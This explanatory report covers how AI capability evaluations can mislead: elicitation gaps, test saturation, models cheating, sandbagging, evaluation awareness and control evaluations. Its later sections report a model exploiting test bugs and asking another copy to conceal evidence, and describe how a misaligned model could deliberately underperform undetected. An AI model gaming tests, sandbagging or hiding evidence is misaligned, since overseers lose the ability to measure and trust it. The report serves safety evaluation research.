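### How much better elicitation adds

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the same model could do with better prompting, tools or fine-tuning. Barnett and Thiergart cite a hacking benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model's tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several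 attempts. In the invented hacking example used earlier to fit a logistic curve, going from 5% to 71% would have taken more than five doublings of training compute.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into training compute. They took a model trained with compute C, found its score with the enhancement, and estimated the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need for the same score. Then

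compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so on these tests the fine-tuning helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

Most of the surveyed enhancements had a gain above 5x, or 2.3 doublings, and many were above 20x, or 4.3 doublings. Fine-tuning for them typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, though some greatly increased the compute needed to run the model.

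| Enhancement | Gain | Doublings | Fine-tuning cost, share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser to answer questions | over 13x | 3.7 | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Using a calculator, search and other tools | over 20x | 4.3 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9x | 3.2 | none | 10x |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions, on programming | over 10x | 3.3 | none | about 80x |
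| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers, on mathematics | over 26x | 4.7 | 0.05% | 200x |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the figures are lower bounds, because the enhanced model beat the largest ordinary model available for comparison. But the results come mostly from the papers that introduced the enhancements, whose researchers had reason to choose tasks where the enhancements worked well. Toolformer barely improved at translation, even though it had a translation tool.

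A company selling a general assistant benefits less from a gain on a narrow task than from an equivalent increase in training compute. But the narrow gain matters when forecasting a dangerous capability, because an attacker will choose whatever enhancement suits the attack. Missing a 5x gain would use up most of the 6x safety margin that Anthropic aimed for in 2023. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety margin of this kind.

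Later estimates, such as Anthropic's 3x a year and Epoch AI's 10x for early reasoning models, are less systematic. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, still cites the 2023 study for the size of such gains and calls for better ways to measure them. It also points out that a developer can hardly test for gains that come from assets it doesn't have. For example, a government could combine a model with classified data on software weaknesses.

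A developer that keeps control of a model can retest it when someone finds a better method. It loses that option once the model's parameters are public or stolen. The Alignment Forum post *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* therefore argues that a risk assessment for an openly released or stolen model should count enhancements that people have yet to invent.

### Whether the gap grows with the model

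Several of the older enhancements helped large models more than small ones. Davidson and colleagues note that small models gained little from worked examples in the prompt, and that step-by-step reasoning usually helped larger models more. On one dataset, adding a system for looking up similar text gave an 8x gain for a model with 172 million parameters and a 17x gain for one with 425 million. Part of that difference may come from which larger models were available for comparison.

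However, companies now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so testers gain less than they did in 2022 by adding a simple version of either. Davidson and colleagues already found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in newer models. Goemans and colleagues expect that as models improve, simple additions will help less, while complex systems, such as several agents working together with many tools, can help more.

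If better scaffolds help stronger models more, a developer that uses the same simple scaffold in every round to keep its results comparable will get a slope that is too shallow. A developer that switches to a better scaffold only for its newest model will get a slope that is too steep. Developers can avoid both errors by testing every model with both the simple scaffold and the best one available, and rerunning the old models whenever the best one changes. The ratio between each model's two results then shows whether the better scaffold's advantage is growing.

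Safeguards can also hide ability. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares models with and without their safeguards and finds that the difference in dangerous capability grows with model size in both families it studied, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It estimates dangerous capability by multiplying how often a model answers dangerous questions by how well it does on related harmless ones. By that measure, the difference would grow even if refusal rates stayed constant, because larger models know more. A developer that tested only the safeguarded models would still miss most of the improvement.

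### When the tasks are too easy or too short

A test can also be too easy for the models it measures. Once a model gets nearly everything right, later models can score little higher, and a curve fitted to the results levels off while their abilities keep growing. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly this can happen, using the example of Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts scored with internet access. When models score this high, a developer can no longer cite a low score as evidence that its model is safe.

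METR's time horizons have no maximum score, but they have a similar problem. As described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a logistic curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and uses it to estimate the length at which the model would succeed half the time. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, that length is close to or beyond the longest tasks tested, and a few results can change the estimate a lot.

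In January, METR (2026) expanded its test collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A developer that plotted such a measurement as an ordinary point on its curve would be mistaking a limit of the test for a property of the model.

METR released a new version of its task collection in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a collection's longest tasks were four times the models'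 current horizon, models would catch up with it within about seven months. METR's own announcement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks are also harder to calibrate because it is expensive to pay several experts to spend weeks on each one. Newsroom America describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates.

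The new collection also includes work that requires judgment, and models did much worse on it. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks therefore overstate what models can do. He compares them with OpenAI's data on its own research work. In that data, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest.

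This is a fair objection to using the chart to forecast when AI will automate research. For biological weapons too, a projection from automatically scored tasks could well give too early a date for the danger. The objection is weaker for hacking, where feedback is quick, much as it is in a benchmark.

### When a model cheats on the test

Results can also depend on how testers treat cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

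| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings in task length. If task length doubles every four months, the choice of rule shifts the result by about a year and a half of progress. METR relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The trend therefore helped METR interpret a measurement that a forecaster would need for checking the trend.

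Counting cheating as failure probably understates a model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly, but counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. In a hacking forecast, finding a weakness in the test environment is relevant evidence, so a developer should record it separately instead of scoring it as a plain failure.

The effect of cheating on measured horizons may be growing. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article by Smith that is labelled as AI-generated, gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours if exploits count as successes, a factor of 2.3. If those figures are right, how cheating was scored made about ten times as much difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR cautions that how prompts and instructions are worded can also affect how often a model cheats.

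### Models that recognise a test

A model may cheat to score higher, but it could also deliberately score lower, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, might recognise a test for hacking ability and do badly on purpose. The developer might then choose security measures that are too weak for the model's real abilities.

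To sandbag, a model must be able to tell that it is being tested, and researchers have tried to measure this ability, known as evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models from four families, with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters, and found that evaluation awareness scales predictably with model size. But the researchers left out the Qwen models because their results were anomalous.

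*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen 2.5 and found no such regularity. It used probes, simple classifiers that detect signs of evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, the Qwen score rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.69 at 7 billion and partly recovered at larger sizes. The Gemma 2 score fell steadily from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion.

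A developer therefore can't count on small models to show when a larger one will recognise its tests. A falling probe score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less able to recognise them, since the information may have moved to a form that the probe detects less well. A high score also doesn't mean that the model behaves differently in tests. The evidence from the most capable models is less formal but more direct. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the environment in which METR was testing it.

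Sandbagging could begin abruptly because it requires a model to recognise the test, have a goal that a low score would serve, and be able to underperform without being detected. Until a model meets all three conditions, its scores reflect its ability as well as the elicitation allows. A trend could therefore hold for many rounds of testing and then break when the last condition is met, even if all three developed gradually.

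Suppose the tests in the first table had been perfect and had shown 1, 2 and 4 hours. The next model can complete 8-hour tasks but deliberately stops at 4. A line fitted to the logarithms of all four results projects 8 hours for the following model, instead of the true 16. This looks like ordinary slowing to the developer. Checking the method on older models would not have exposed the problem, because none of them had held back.

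A forecast made before the test offers some protection. If a model scores far below the forecast, the developer has a reason to look for weak elicitation or concealment before accepting that progress has slowed. This works only for large shortfalls, because when a forecast is as uncertain as the one from 14 successes in the earlier hacking example, a model could hide much of its ability and still score within the expected range.

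### What fine-tuning can recover

Developers usually address both weak elicitation and sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on the task. They train it on correct solutions or reward it for success, which works against any tendency to do badly. If a small amount of training produces a large improvement, the model probably had most of the ability already. Some of the improvement may be newly learned, but an attacker who stole the model could teach it the same thing.

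There is good evidence that fine-tuning helps against weak elicitation. It accounts for many of the gains Davidson and colleagues found, and Snell and colleagues used it to make weak models succeed earlier. But there is little reason to think the models in these experiments were trying to hide anything, so the results don't show how well fine-tuning would work against a model that was.

Barnett and Thiergart think it might work where people can supply the training examples, such as attacks on known software weaknesses. They argue that it fails for superhuman abilities, because people can't write examples of attacks they haven't thought of. Testers could get around this by rewarding success where a program can check the result, as in hacking, but they would still miss methods they hadn't built an environment for.

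Companies do include fine-tuning in their plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that lists fine-tuning, prompt optimisation, tools and teams of agents, and calls for extrapolating the effort to the resources a likely attacker would have. The review gives the framework 75% on this point and notes that it doesn't specify how much compute the company would use for fine-tuning.

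Testers can also look directly for signs of concealment. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions, along with access to the model's unedited written reasoning. METR considered it a good sign that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's bad behaviour, which included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. It also credited OpenAI with not training the model on the content of that reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR might become more worried if a later model showed far fewer signs of bad behaviour, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary tests before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

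The threat determines how much of the gap a developer has to close. For misuse, testers need only get more out of the model than attackers could. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" For a model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have to get close to the true limit of its ability, and they see no current way to show that anyone has.

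For that second threat, a developer can test its safeguards instead of trying to prove that the model is incapable. Redwood Research has been developing control evaluations, which assume that the model will try to defeat the safeguards. People, often with help from AI, look for a strategy the model could use to get past the safeguards, and the model is then tested on whether it can carry that strategy out. A model could sandbag this last step, so a cautious developer would assume that the model can carry out the best strategy people found, and judge whether the safeguards would still stop it.
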